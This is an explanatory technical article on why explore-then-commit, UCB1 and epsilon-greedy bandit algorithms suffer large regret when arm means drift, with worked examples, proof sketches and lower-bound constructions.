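# Why explore-then-commit and UCB fail when rewards drift

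## The bandit problem, the two algorithms and what it means for rewards to drift

In a multi-armed bandit problem, an algorithm picks one of several options in each round and receives a random reward from it, but does not see what rewards the other options would have given. It has to use the same rounds both to find out which option has the highest average reward and to collect as much reward as possible. The name comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". Lattimore and Szepesvári, in *Bandit Algorithms*, trace the problem to a 1933 article by William Thompson, who was interested in medical trials and the cruelty of continuing to assign drugs blindly when the results already favour one of them.

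Explore-then-commit and UCB (upper confidence bound) are two standard algorithms for this problem. Both are proven to lose little compared with always taking the best option, as long as each option's average reward never changes. But average rewards often do change. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (Garivier and Moulines, 2008) gives the examples of a radio channel that is free more often at some times than at others, and of the news stories that a website's visitors want to read. When the averages change, the proofs no longer apply, and either algorithm can keep losing a constant amount per round.

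### Arms, means and gaps

Each option is an *arm*, K is the number of arms, and the total number of rounds, T, is the *horizon*. An arm's *mean* is its expected reward, and its *gap* is how far its mean falls below the best arm's mean.

In an example from Lattimore and Szepesvári, the designers of a shopping site have to put the "buy it now" button at the top or bottom of the page. Each visitor is a round and each position is an arm. The reward is 1 if the visitor buys and 0 otherwise, so an arm's mean is the probability of a sale. Suppose 4% of visitors buy when the button is at the top and 3% when it is at the bottom. The means are then 0.04 and 0.03, and the bottom position has a gap of 0.01. The designers don't know these numbers. They lose 0.01 sales on average each time they show a visitor the bottom button, but if they stop showing it too early, a lucky streak may lead them to settle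 on the wrong position.

This is the trade-off between *exploring* (playing an arm to learn about it) and *exploiting* (playing the arm that looks best so far). Lattimore and Szepesvári illustrate it with a two-lever machine after ten pulls, five on each lever. The left lever has paid $10 twice and nothing three times, for an average of $4. The right lever has paid $10 once, for an average of $2. With ten pulls left, the left lever looks better, but five pulls are so few that the right lever's lower average may be due to chance.

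Robbins (1952) gave the problem its general mathematical form in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*. A player repeatedly chooses which of two coins of unknown bias to toss and wins a dollar for every head. Robbins's solution was to toss the coin with the higher average so far, except in increasingly rare rounds, fixed in advance, when the player tosses a preassigned coin regardless of results. He showed that the average winnings per toss approach those of the better coin.

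### Explore-then-commit

Explore-then-commit does all of its exploring at the start:

1. Play each of the K arms m times, which takes mK rounds.
2. Work out each arm's *empirical mean*, the average of the rewards observed from it.
3. Play the arm with the highest empirical mean in every remaining round.

The user picks m in advance. With two arms, m = 100 and a horizon of 10,000, the algorithm explores for 200 rounds and then plays one arm for the remaining 9,800. A larger m makes the algorithm less likely to commit to the worse arm by chance, but uses more rounds exploring that arm.

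Explore-then-commit works like an A/B test. Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016), in *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies*, describe a company that shows two website layouts equally often for a while and then displays the winner for the rest of the month. They credit the name to Perchet and colleagues and use it a little more broadly, to include algorithms that use the data to choose when to stop testing. Under either definition, rewards that arrive after the algorithm commits have no effect on which arm it plays.

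### UCB1

UCB never commits. It gives every arm a score, which it recomputes each round, and the score is deliberately generous to arms with few observations. In the best-known version, UCB1, the steps are:

1. Play each arm once.
2. In each later round, compute for every arm the *index*

   index = empirical mean + √(2 ln t / n),

   where t is the number of rounds played so far, n is the number of times the algorithm has played that arm, and ln is the natural logarithm.
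3. Play the arm with the largest index, record the reward, and go back to step 2.

The square-root term is the *confidence bonus*, an allowance for chance error in the empirical mean. It shrinks as the algorithm plays the arm more. At t = 10,000, the bonus is about 0.43 for an arm with 100 plays and about 0.06 for an arm with 5,000. If the algorithm stops playing an arm, n stays fixed while t grows, so the bonus rises, but slowly, because t appears only inside a logarithm. For an arm that stays at 100 plays, the bonus rises from 0.37 at round 1,000 to 0.43 at round 10,000.

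The two-lever machine shows how the algorithms differ. UCB1 is designed for rewards between 0 and 1, so a $10 payment counts as 1. After the ten pulls, the empirical means are 0.4 and 0.2, and both levers have a bonus of 0.96. The left lever has the larger index, 1.36 against 1.16, so UCB1 pulls it. If it pays nothing, the left index falls to 1.23 and the right index rises to 1.18, so UCB1 pulls left again. If that pull also pays nothing, the left index falls to 1.13 and the right index rises to 1.20, so UCB1 goes back to the right lever. Explore-then-commit with m = 5 would have chosen the left lever after the tenth pull and stayed there whatever it paid.

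Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, introduced the first rules based on upper confidence bounds, but they were hard to compute. R. Agrawal simplified the index in 1995, and Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, derived UCB1 from Agrawal's version and proved a guarantee for it that holds after any number of rounds. Other papers vary the bonus. Mendelson and Tadmor (2025), in *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia*, study both UCB with ln T in place of ln t, which requires knowing the horizon in advance, and a version that doesn't need the horizon. Garivier and Moulines replace the 2 in UCB1's bonus with an adjustable constant.

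### Static and dynamic regret

The usual measure of an algorithm's performance is its *regret*, the expected reward it loses by comparison with some benchmark. With fixed means the benchmark is obvious: play the best arm every time. When means change there are two natural benchmarks. Write μᵢ(t) for the mean of arm i in round t (its *current mean*, when t is the present round) and G for the algorithm's expected total reward. Then

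static regret = maxᵢ Σₜ μᵢ(t) − G

dynamic regret = Σₜ maxᵢ μᵢ(t) − G

Static regret compares the algorithm with the single arm that earns the most over all T rounds. Dynamic regret compares it with an imaginary player who picks the best arm in each round. Their formulas differ only in the order of the maximum and the sum.

If no mean ever changes, both benchmarks equal T times the best mean, so the two regrets are equal. They are also equal if the means move but the same arm stays best in every round. They differ when the best arm changes, because a player restricted to one arm must then play an inferior arm in some rounds, and each such round adds its gap to the difference. Dynamic regret is therefore never the smaller of the two, as *Regret Bounds for Competitive Resource Allocation with Endogenous Costs* (2026) notes for a related allocation problem. Subtracting one regret from the other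 cancels G, so the difference depends only on how the means move, not on the algorithm.

Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014) point out in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* that this difference can grow in proportion to T, so a small static regret does not guarantee a small dynamic regret. Garivier and Moulines therefore measure regret against a strategy that tracks the best arm at each step. Most later work on changing rewards does the same, according to *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization* (2026), though researchers disagree about whether that benchmark is always the right one.

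The most important property of regret is how it grows with the horizon T. An algorithm that loses 0.2 per round indefinitely has a regret of 0.2T. This is *linear regret*, where the average loss per round never shrinks. When regret grows more slowly than T, the average loss per round goes to zero. Explore-then-commit and UCB1 both have regret guarantees of this kind when the means are fixed.

### Means that move on their own

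A mean can change because of the algorithm's choices or regardless of them. In the closing remarks of their 2002 paper, Auer and colleagues describe machines that change state only when someone plays them. Besbes and colleagues trace this model to work by Gittins and Jones in 1974. An advert behaves roughly like this if people tire of it as they see it more often.

Peter Whittle introduced the other case in 1988 under the name *restless bandits*. Their arms change whether or not anyone plays them (Weber and Weiss, 1990, *On an index policy for restless bandits*). Judging by Niño-Mora's 2026 review, *Markovian restless bandits and index policies*, the literature on them is still growing fast. In the shop example, the button positions would be restless if more and more visitors arrived on phones, where (say) the bottom button is easier to reach. The shift to phones would happen whichever button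 the designers were showing.

The distinction affects what an algorithm can observe. If an arm changes only when played, the algorithm gets a new reward from that arm each time it changes. A restless arm can change while the algorithm is playing another arm, and the algorithm's data then contain no evidence of the change.

The drifting rewards that cause trouble for explore-then-commit and UCB are restless. Garivier and Moulines note that their model is a special case of Whittle's restless bandit. In Whittle's version, as Besbes and colleagues explain, the arms follow a known random process, whereas explore-then-commit and UCB start with no information about how the means will move.

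### Breakpoints and variation

No algorithm can do well if the means may jump anywhere in every round, so researchers who study changing rewards assume a limit on the amount of change. They mostly use two such limits.

One measure of drift is the number of *breakpoints*. Mendelson and Tadmor define a breakpoint as a round in which the reward distributions differ from those of the round before. Rewards are *piecewise-stationary* if their distributions stay constant between a limited number of breakpoints. Some authors count the constant segments instead, which gives one more than the number of breakpoints.

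The other limit is the *variation budget*, which Besbes and colleagues brought to bandits. In each round, take the arm whose mean moved most since the round before, note the size of that move, and add these up over the horizon:

total variation = Σₜ maxᵢ |μᵢ(t+1) − μᵢ(t)|

The budget V is an upper limit on this total. A five-round example with two arms and coin-toss rewards shows how to compute both measures.

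| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of arm A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Mean of arm B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Largest move since the round before | – | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |

The distributions change in rounds 3 and 5, so there are two breakpoints. The total variation is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. Both arms move in round 3, but only A's move counts because it is larger.

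Besbes and colleagues use a larger instance in their analysis, with 64 rounds split into four blocks of 16. In each block, one randomly drawn arm has mean 0.75 and the rest have mean 0.5. There are at most three breakpoints, each moving the means by 0.25, so the variation is at most 0.75, within their budget of 1.

The budget does not depend on when the rewards change. Besbes and colleagues plot two patterns with the same budget of 3, one with the change spread smoothly over the whole horizon and the other with all of it in the first third. Budgets in different papers may not be comparable. The October 2026 paper *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* warns that some authors measure the change in the whole reward distribution. That quantity can be large even when the means barely move.

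### Two examples with 10,000 rounds

Two small examples illustrate the definitions. Both have two arms and a horizon of T = 10,000, and arm B's mean stays at 0.5 throughout. Arm A's mean changes on a fixed schedule, whether or not the algorithm plays it.

In the JUMP example, arm A has a mean of 0.7 for the first 5,000 rounds and 0.3 for the remaining 5,000. In the DRIFT example, A's mean falls linearly from 0.7 in round 1 to 0.3 in round 10,000, or about 0.00004 per round. The two arms' means cross halfway through, so in both examples A is better for the first 5,000 rounds and B for the last 5,000.

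| | JUMP | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Breakpoints | 1 | 9,999 |
| Total variation | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Gap of the worse arm | 0.2 in every round | shrinks from 0.2 to almost 0, then widens to 0.2 |
| Expected reward from playing A throughout | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Expected reward from playing B throughout | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Expected reward from the best arm of each round | 6,000 | about 5,500 |

The two cases have the same variation V but very different numbers of breakpoints. In DRIFT every round after the first is a breakpoint, so a guarantee that depends on the number of breakpoints is useless there, while one that depends on V is the same in both cases.

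In both examples, playing either arm throughout earns 5,000, which is the static benchmark. The dynamic benchmark is higher by 1,000 in JUMP (5,000 rounds with a gap of 0.2) and by about 500 in DRIFT, where the gap averages 0.1 over the second half. If either example is stretched to a longer horizon T, the difference grows in proportion, to 0.1T in JUMP and about 0.05T in DRIFT. In JUMP, playing A to the end gives a static regret of zero and a dynamic regret of 1,000, while switching to B at exactly the right moment gives a static regret of minus 1,000 and a dynamic regret of zero.

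## How the stationary proofs work and which steps need fixed means

When the means are fixed, every play of a worse arm loses that arm's gap on average, so

regret = sum over the worse arms of (gap × expected number of plays).

The proofs for explore-then-commit and UCB1 both start here and go on to show that the algorithm seldom plays a worse arm. For that they need a limit on how far an empirical mean can stray from the true mean by chance, and Hoeffding's inequality supplies it. For n independent rewards between 0 and 1 that all have mean μ,

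P(empirical mean ≥ μ + a) ≤ exp(−2na²),

and the same limit applies to an empirical mean that is too low by a or more. The probability falls very fast as n grows. An average that is too high by 0.1 has a probability of at most 0.14 after 100 plays, and of about 2 in a billion after 1,000. The condition that all n rewards have the same mean looks harmless, but it is the one that drift violates.

### The explore-then-commit bound

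With two arms whose mean rewards differ by Δ, exploration plays the worse arm m times, which adds mΔ to the expected regret. Each later round adds nothing if the algorithm committed to the better arm and Δ if it committed to the worse one.

It commits to the worse arm only if that arm's empirical mean came out at least as high as the better arm's, so chance has to close a distance of Δ. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to the difference between the two empirical means, puts the probability of this at no more than exp(−mΔ²). Therefore

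regret ≤ mΔ + (T − 2m) Δ exp(−mΔ²).

If the means from the first half of JUMP, 0.7 and 0.5, lasted for all 10,000 rounds, exploration with m = 100 would add 20 to the regret. The probability of committing to the wrong arm would be at most 0.018, and the total regret bound would be 56. The 0.018 comes from Hoeffding's inequality and is loose, since the true probability is roughly 0.002.

Raising m increases the exploration cost and shrinks the other term. The two balance when m is about ln(TΔ²)/Δ², which makes the bound about (1 + ln(TΔ²))/Δ. The best m therefore grows only slowly with the horizon but very quickly as the gap narrows. At T = 10,000 it is 150 for a gap of 0.2 and 1,288 for a gap of 0.05. Using the wrong one is expensive:

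| Upper bound on regret, T = 10,000 | Gap 0.2 | Gap 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| m = 150 | 35 | 341 |
| m = 1,288 | 258 | 79 |

The gap is usually unknown, and Garivier and colleagues call a fixed exploration length "hopeless" in that case. One compromise is to choose m from the horizon alone. Whatever the gap, Δ exp(−mΔ²) is at most 0.43/√m, so the regret is at most m + 0.43T/√m, and with m proportional to T^(2/3) both terms grow like T^(2/3). *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026), a survey, sets the exploration length this way, apart from a logarithmic factor. The resulting regret is sublinear but grows much faster than logarithmic regret.

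Using the observed rewards to choose when to stop exploring helps more. Garivier and colleagues prove that with two arms, normally distributed rewards and an unknown gap, the best explore-then-commit algorithm of this kind has regret of about 4 ln(T)/Δ on long horizons. Algorithms that never commit, including some versions of UCB, reach 2 ln(T)/Δ, so having to commit doubles the regret even with fixed means.

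### The UCB1 bound

UCB1 doesn't need to know the gap or the horizon. The 2002 proof by Auer and colleagues puts an upper bound on the expected number of times UCB1 plays any worse arm, whose gap is again Δ.

1. UCB1 plays the worse arm in round t only if that arm's index is at least as large as the best arm's. For this to happen, at least one of these three statements must be true:
   - the best arm's empirical mean is below its true mean by its whole bonus or more;
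   - the worse arm's empirical mean is above its true mean by its whole bonus or more;
   - the worse arm's bonus is more than half the gap.

UCB1 can choose the worse arm only if the best arm's estimate is too low by at least its bonus, the worse arm's estimate is too high by at least its bonus, or the worse arm's bonus is more than half the gap Δ between the true means. If all three are false, the best arm's index is above its true mean, and the worse arm's index is below its own true mean plus two bonuses, which add up to at most the gap, so the best arm has the larger index. The worse arm's bonus, √(2 ln t / n) after n plays, is more than half the gap only while n is below 8 ln t / Δ². After that, UCB1 can choose the worse arm only because of a bad estimate. For a given number of plays, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that an arm's estimate is off by the bonus or more in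 a given direction at exp(−2n × 2 ln t / n) = exp(−4 ln t) = 1/t⁴, or one in 100 million in round 100. The bonus is shaped so that n cancels out, which gives heavily and lightly played arms the same bound. The two arms can have at most t² combinations of play counts in round t, and either estimate can be bad in each, so the probability of a bad estimate in that round is at most 2/t². Summed over all rounds, this comes to no more than π²/3, or about 3.3.

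Altogether, the expected number of plays of the worse arm is at most

8 ln T / Δ² + 1 + π²/3.

With two arms, multiplying the bound on plays of the worse arm by the gap Δ gives a regret of at most 8 ln T / Δ plus a small constant. For a gap of 0.2 and 10,000 rounds, the bounds are 1,846 plays of the worse arm and a regret of 369. For a million rounds, the regret bound rises only to 553.

In the same paper, Auer and colleagues analyse a more complicated rule, UCB2, that brings the factor of 8 as close to 1/2 as the user likes. The bound is also uninformative for small gaps on short horizons. With a gap of 0.05, it allows 29,000 plays of the worse arm in 10,000 rounds.

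The proof considers every combination of play counts because an algorithm's number of plays depends on the rewards it has seen, while Hoeffding's inequality applies to a number fixed in advance. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) gives an example in which an algorithm plays an arm in rounds 1 and 2, plays it in round 3 only if both rewards were 0, and never plays it again. If the arm has been played three times, its first two rewards must have been 0, so the three rewards are not a fair sample. The proof avoids this problem by applying Hoeffding's inequality to the average of the first j rewards for each fixed j, then adding up the probabilities.

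Many later proofs follow the same pattern. *Why Most Optimism Bandit Algorithms Have the Same Regret Analysis* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) reduces the proofs for UCB and several related algorithms to one condition. With high probability, each arm's empirical mean must stay within its confidence radius of μᵢ after every number of plays from 1 to T. The rest is algebra, apart from a small allowance for the case where the condition fails. The condition uses the same μᵢ for all T play counts, so it makes sense only if the arm's mean is fixed.

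### The same steps with moving means

The proofs need each arm's mean reward to stay fixed, but other features of its rewards can change. Auer and colleagues point out that an arm's rewards don't even have to be independent, as long as the expected value of the next one, given the earlier ones, is always the same. For example, the UCB1 bound would still hold if an arm switched from tossing a fair coin for a reward of 0 or 1 to giving exactly 0.5 every time. Changing means cause problems for almost every step of the proofs. In their conclusion, Auer and colleagues list changing means as a possible extension and write that they do not know whether their techniques would carry over.

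When the means move, the gap changes over time, so the same number of plays can add very different amounts of regret. In JUMP, a play of arm A adds no regret in the first half and 0.2 in the second. A proof therefore has to count only an arm's plays in rounds when it isn't the best, and it needs a single value to use as the gap. Garivier and Moulines use the arm's smallest gap in those rounds. In JUMP that is 0.2, as before. In DRIFT it is 0.00002, the gap just after the means cross, and the threshold of 8 ln T / Δ² becomes about 184 billion plays.

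When means drift, the timing of an arm's plays also matters. With fixed means, the tenth play of an arm has the same expected reward in round 20 as in round 9,000, so the average of the first j rewards has the same expected value whenever those plays occur. Garivier and Moulines deliberately label each reward by its round instead of its place in the sequence of plays, and note that the choice makes no difference in the stationary case. In JUMP, 100 plays of arm A have an expected average of 0.7 if they all occur in the first half, 0.5 if they are spread evenly over the horizon, and 0.3 if they all occur in the second half.

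Because of this, the proof can no longer just add up failure probabilities over play counts. To cover every possible average, it would have to add them up over every set of rounds in which the plays could have happened. There are more than 10¹³⁹ ways to place 100 plays in 1,000 rounds, so a failure probability of 1/t⁴, which is one in a trillion at round 1,000, is far too large for the sum to give a useful bound.

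Hoeffding's inequality also has a version for independent rewards with different means, but it bounds the distance between the empirical mean and the average of those means. Better counting wouldn't fix this, because the confidence interval is for the average of the arm's past means, while regret depends on its current mean.

As a result, the best arm's index can lie well below its true mean. Suppose UCB1 has played an arm 500 times while its mean was 0.3, and the mean then jumps to 0.9. In round 5,000 the arm's bonus is 0.18, so its index is about 0.48. If the mean were fixed, the chance of such an underestimate would be at most about 2 in 10¹⁵ by Hoeffding's inequality, but here it is almost certain. If the other arm has a fixed mean of 0.6, its index is nearly always above 0.6, so UCB1 keeps playing it.

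An arm whose mean has fallen causes the opposite error. By the end of the first half of JUMP, UCB1 has played arm A several thousand times, far more than 8 ln T / Δ². In the proof, an arm played that often is well estimated and will be chosen again only by bad luck. But once A's mean drops to 0.3, all of those samples are stale. The play count n still includes them, so the bonus stays small even though UCB1 has no samples from the new mean.

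The explore-then-commit proof has fewer steps that need fixed means. If the means stay fixed during exploration, exp(−mΔ²) still bounds the probability of choosing the arm that was worse *during exploration*. The rest of the bound counts no regret after a correct choice, which is no longer valid if the means change later. In JUMP with m = 100, the algorithm commits to A, the better arm during exploration, with probability at least 98%, and then loses 0.2 per round for the whole second half.

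### Noise and drift bias

All the trouble with the estimates comes down to one identity. Suppose an algorithm has played an arm n times by round t. Write each reward as its mean in that round plus a chance error, so that the reward in round s is μ(s) + ε(s). Average over the n plays and subtract the current mean:

empirical mean − μ(t) = [average of ε(s)] + [average of μ(s) − μ(t)]

= noise + drift bias.

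With fixed means, every μ(s) equals μ(t), so the drift bias is zero. In *On Instability of Minimax Optimal Optimism-Based Bandit Algorithms*, Praharaj and Khamaru (2025) write the stationary estimation error, which consists only of chance errors. Garivier and Moulines split the error of an average that gives old rewards less weight into the same two parts, which they call "fluctuations" and "bias".

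Drift bias is different from the bias that bandit data have even when the means are fixed. If the arm is a fair coin in the example where the algorithm plays a third time only after two zeros, its expected empirical mean is 0.54. This is above 0.5 because only bad starts get a third play, which can raise their average. The extra 0.04 is part of the noise. It arises because rewards influence the number of plays, and the stationary proofs already account for it.

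The noise also stays under control when the means move and the algorithm chooses its own times to play. Garivier and Moulines prove this with a martingale argument. A martingale is a running quantity whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals its present value, like a gambler's total winnings in a fair game. UCB1 decides whether to play an arm in round s using only the rewards from earlier rounds. Given those rewards, ε(s) has an expected value of zero, whatever μ(s) happens to be. The total noise is therefore a martingale, and the rest of the argument goes like this:

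1. For rewards between 0 and 1 and any positive number λ, the expected value of exp(λε(s)) is at most exp(λ²/8). The limit doesn't contain μ(s), so it is the same before and after a change.
2. It follows that exp(λ × total noise − λ²n/8) has an expected value of at most 1 in every round.
3. A positive quantity with an expected value of at most 1 exceeds 1/p with a probability of at most p. So, except with probability p, the total noise is at most ln(1/p)/λ + λn/8.
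4. If n were known in advance, the best λ would be √(8 ln(1/p)/n), and the average noise would be at most √(ln(1/p)/(2n)). This is exactly Hoeffding's limit.
5. Since n is random, Garivier and Moulines divide its possible values into ranges, use one λ for each range, and add up the probabilities.

If each range's upper end is 1.3 times its lower end, the last step multiplies the failure probability by about 4 ln t and changes the 2 in Hoeffding's exponent to 1.99. At round 10,000, the chance that the noise exceeds UCB1's bonus is still at most about 4 in 10¹⁵.

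Garivier and Moulines note that if the allowance for noise were a fixed multiple of 1/√n, some rule for choosing when to play would almost surely make the noise exceed it in the long run. The allowance must therefore be larger, and the ln t in UCB1's bonus makes it grow with time.

The bonus accounts for noise but not for drift bias, because its formula contains only t and n. Two arms with 500 plays each have the same bonus, even if one arm's mean has never changed and the other's has just changed completely.

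### A narrow interval around the wrong value

If an arm has returned 500 rewards while its mean was 0.8 and another 500 since its mean fell to 0.4, its empirical mean will be close to 0.6. Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% interval with a radius of √(ln 40 / 2,000), or 0.043, so the interval runs from about 0.56 to 0.64. The current mean is 0.4, so drift has biased the estimate by about 0.2, more than four times the radius.

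Ten times as much data in the same proportions would make things worse, because the radius would shrink to 0.014 while the centre stayed at 0.6. Using only the last 500 rewards would move the centre to about 0.4 and give a radius of 0.061, so the interval would be wider but would contain the right answer. Algorithms that forget old rewards reduce bias in the same way, but their estimates are noisier.

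New rewards reduce the bias slowly. After n total plays, the 500 old rewards add 200/n to the average, and the radius of the interval is 1.36/√n. The interval therefore reaches 0.4 again only when n is about 21,700, which takes some 20,700 more plays at the new mean.

Gradual drift has the same effect without any jump. This is what would happen in DRIFT to an algorithm that played arm A in every round:

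| Round | Current mean of A | Average of past means | Drift bias | UCB1 bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 3,000 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| 5,000 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The bias overtakes the bonus at around round 3,450, when A is still the better arm by 0.06. No single round contributes anything noticeable.

The UCB1 proof can absorb a certain amount of drift bias. Put the bias into the comparison of indexes and assume that the noise in both arms stays within the bonuses. UCB1 can then play the worse arm only if

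2 × (worse arm's bonus) ≥ gap − (worse arm's drift bias − best arm's drift bias).

Suppose the gap is 0.2, the worse arm has a bias of 0.05 and the best arm has none. The right-hand side is then 0.15, and the threshold of 8 ln T / Δ² rises from 1,842 plays to 3,275. The regret is larger but still logarithmic, as long as the bias stays at or below 0.05.

Krishnamurthy describes a similar tolerance for a bias unrelated to time. Linear bandit algorithms assume that each arm's mean is a linear function of known features, but the true means may depart from that assumption. Logarithmic regret is still possible if each arm's departure is at most a fixed fraction, less than one half, of its gap. Without such a restriction, standard algorithms can have linear regret.

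An arm's current mean plus its drift bias is the average of its past means, so the right-hand side of the inequality simplifies to the best arm's past average minus the worse arm's. UCB1's proof therefore still limits the number of plays, but only for the arm with the lower past average. In the second half of JUMP, B's past average is 0.5 and A's starts at 0.7. The right-hand side starts at −0.2, which is below any bonus, so the proof puts no limit on plays of A until enough of them at 0.3 have pulled its past average below 0.5.

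## Explore-then-commit after the means move

Explore-then-commit does not use any reward that arrives after it commits. If the means then drift so that another arm becomes best, it keeps pulling the wrong arm until its chosen arm is best again. Old rewards distort UCB1's averages, but UCB1 keeps updating them with new ones.

### The two examples

This example leaves out noise to isolate the effect of drift, so each play returns exactly the arm's current mean. The algorithm alternates between A and B while it explores, so it samples both over the same period.

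In JUMP with m = 500, exploration lasts 1,000 rounds, including 500 plays of B that each lose 0.2, for a regret of 100. The empirical means are then 0.7 and 0.5, so the algorithm commits to A. It loses nothing more until A's mean falls after round 5,000. It then loses 0.2 in each of the last 5,000 rounds, which adds 1,000 and brings the total to 1,100. The static regret is only 100, because playing A throughout is no better in the second half.

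The algorithm's mean reward drops from 0.7 to 0.3, but no step of the algorithm uses those rewards. Even if each reward were only 0 or 1, 100 rounds would be enough to detect the drop. If A's mean were still 0.7, the chance of averaging 0.5 or less over 100 plays would be at most about 1 in 3,000, by Hoeffding's inequality.

Changing m doesn't help either:

| m | Last exploration round | A's empirical mean | Regret in JUMP |
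|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.70 | 1,000 |
| 150 | 300 | 0.70 | 1,030 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 0.70 | 1,100 |
| 2,500 | 5,000 | 0.70 | 1,500 |
| 4,000 | 8,000 | 0.55 | 1,200 |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 0.50 | 1,000 |

When m is above 2,500, exploration continues past the jump and A's empirical mean falls to 0.3 + 1,000/m. This stays above 0.5 until m reaches 5,000, when exploration takes up the whole horizon. The algorithm therefore commits to A for every m below 5,000, and the regret is never below 1,000, or T/10.

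Noise can't bring the expected regret below that figure. An algorithm that explores in the same way but then commits to an arm by tossing a fair coin loses 0.1 per round on average, or 1,000 in total, whatever m is, because in every round of JUMP one arm loses 0.2 and the other loses nothing. Explore-then-commit could beat it only by committing to B more than half the time, because committing to B loses less than committing to A. But A has the higher average mean over the exploration rounds for every m below 5,000, so explore-then-commit picks A at least half the time.

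Regret is lower in DRIFT and builds up more gradually. With m = 500, exploration adds about 90 to the regret, A's empirical mean is about 0.68, and the algorithm commits to A. This choice adds no regret until the means cross halfway through, and the gap stays tiny for a while afterwards. The regret added since the crossing is about 20 after 1,000 rounds, 80 after 2,000 and 500 (0.05T) after 5,000, which brings the total to about 590. The coin-toss comparison also applies here and gives a minimum regret of about 500 for every m.

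### One breakpoint just after exploration

JUMP limits the damage to 0.2 per round and leaves the algorithm with the right arm for half the horizon. Mendelson and Tadmor work out how bad a single breakpoint can be. Their first theorem states that for any number of arms K, and any m up to T/K, there is a problem with one breakpoint on which explore-then-commit has a dynamic regret of at least T − m. The proof constructs the problem, again without noise:

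1. During the mK exploration rounds, arm K pays 1 and every other arm pays 0.
2. After exploration, arm K's empirical mean is 1 and the others are 0, so the algorithm commits to arm K.
3. In the very next round, arm K's reward drops to 0 and arm 1's rises to 1. The rewards then stay the same until the end.
4. Some arm pays 1 in every round, so always playing the best arm earns T. Explore-then-commit earns 1 only in its m exploration plays of arm K. Its regret is therefore T − m.

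Because m is at most T/K, the regret is at least (1 − 1/K)T. With two arms, m = 500 and 10,000 rounds, the regret is 9,500 out of a possible 10,000. The static regret is also large, at 8,500, because arm 1 alone earns 9,000 over the horizon and the algorithm earns 500.

The bound is lowest when m = T/K. The algorithm then explores for all T rounds and earns T/K, the same as the expected reward from picking an arm at random in every round.

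The breakpoint in this proof depends on m, but with two arms, a change at a fixed time can defeat every choice of m. Consider an extreme version of JUMP in which A gives a reward of 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, while B does the reverse. The coin-toss argument now gives a loss of half a unit per round. Explore-then-commit therefore has a regret of at least T/2 on this one problem for every m, which matches the theorem's (1 − 1/K)T with K = 2.

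Mendelson and Tadmor treat the theorem as a warm-up and say it is unsurprising. Its main use is to isolate the mechanism they call *belief inertia*, in which observations from before a change make an algorithm slow to revise its ranking of the arms. Explore-then-commit is the extreme case because it never revises its ranking after it commits.

### Why tuning m cannot help

Tuning m protects only against the worse arm looking better by chance. The one-breakpoint problem has no noise, so for every m the algorithm commits to the arm that was best throughout exploration. All of the loss after exploration comes from the change in means.

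In JUMP, the stationary choice of m = 150 gives a regret of 1,030, compared with a bound of 35 if the means had stayed fixed.

Letting the data decide when to stop exploring doesn't avoid this problem. Suppose a two-arm version alternates between arms that pay a steady 1 and 0 until the evidence is strong enough, then commits. If the breakpoint comes just after it commits, it loses 1 in every remaining round. A more cautious stopping rule commits later but loses half a unit per round on average while it alternates, so with two arms the regret is still at least T/2.

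### Exploring at random for ever

The obvious fix is to keep exploring. *Epsilon-greedy*, the simplest algorithm that does this, first plays each arm once. In each later round, with probability ε, it plays an arm chosen uniformly at random, and otherwise it plays the arm with the highest empirical mean. Every arm keeps producing new observations, so the empirical means will eventually reflect any lasting change.

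Epsilon-greedy may not have enough time to adapt after the means change. In their second theorem, Mendelson and Tadmor prove that for every ε between 0 and 1, epsilon-greedy has a regret of at least T/8 on some problem with at most one breakpoint. If the horizon T is at least two rounds longer than the number of arms, the same problem works for every ε. In that problem, arm 1 always gives a reward of 0.5, arm 2 gives 0 in the first half and 1 in the second, and any other arms always give 0.

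Arm 1 has the highest empirical mean in the first half, so the algorithm plays arm 2 only when it explores (and once at the start). If it has collected B zeros from arm 2 by the breakpoint, then after y new plays, each with reward 1, arm 2's empirical mean is y/(B + y), which is below 0.5 as long as y is less than B. The algorithm therefore needs B new observations of arm 2, all from exploration, before it will choose that arm without exploring.

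A larger ε produces new observations faster, but it also leaves more old zeros to outweigh. With two arms and ε = 0.1, the algorithm explores arm 2 about once every 20 rounds, so by round 5,000 it has about 250 zeros. Collecting 250 new observations takes another 5,000 rounds, which is all that remain. With ε = 0.2, there are about 500 zeros and a new observation arrives about every 10 rounds, so collecting 500 new observations also takes 5,000 rounds.

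Let N be the number of rounds in each half, excluding the first K rounds. The number of exploratory plays of arm 2 has the same probability distribution in both halves, and the opening play adds one more zero reward, so the chance that arm 2 fails to catch up by the end is at least one half. Arm 1 therefore keeps its lead for at least N/2 rounds on average. Each non-exploring round in that time loses 0.5, for an expected loss of at least (1 − ε)N/4. Exploration adds at least εN/2 over the two halves. The total is at least N/4, or about T/8, for every ε.

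For ε = 0.1, two arms and 10,000 rounds, the proof guarantees a regret of at least 1,375. The actual regret is about 2,400, because arm 2 usually catches up only near the end, if at all.

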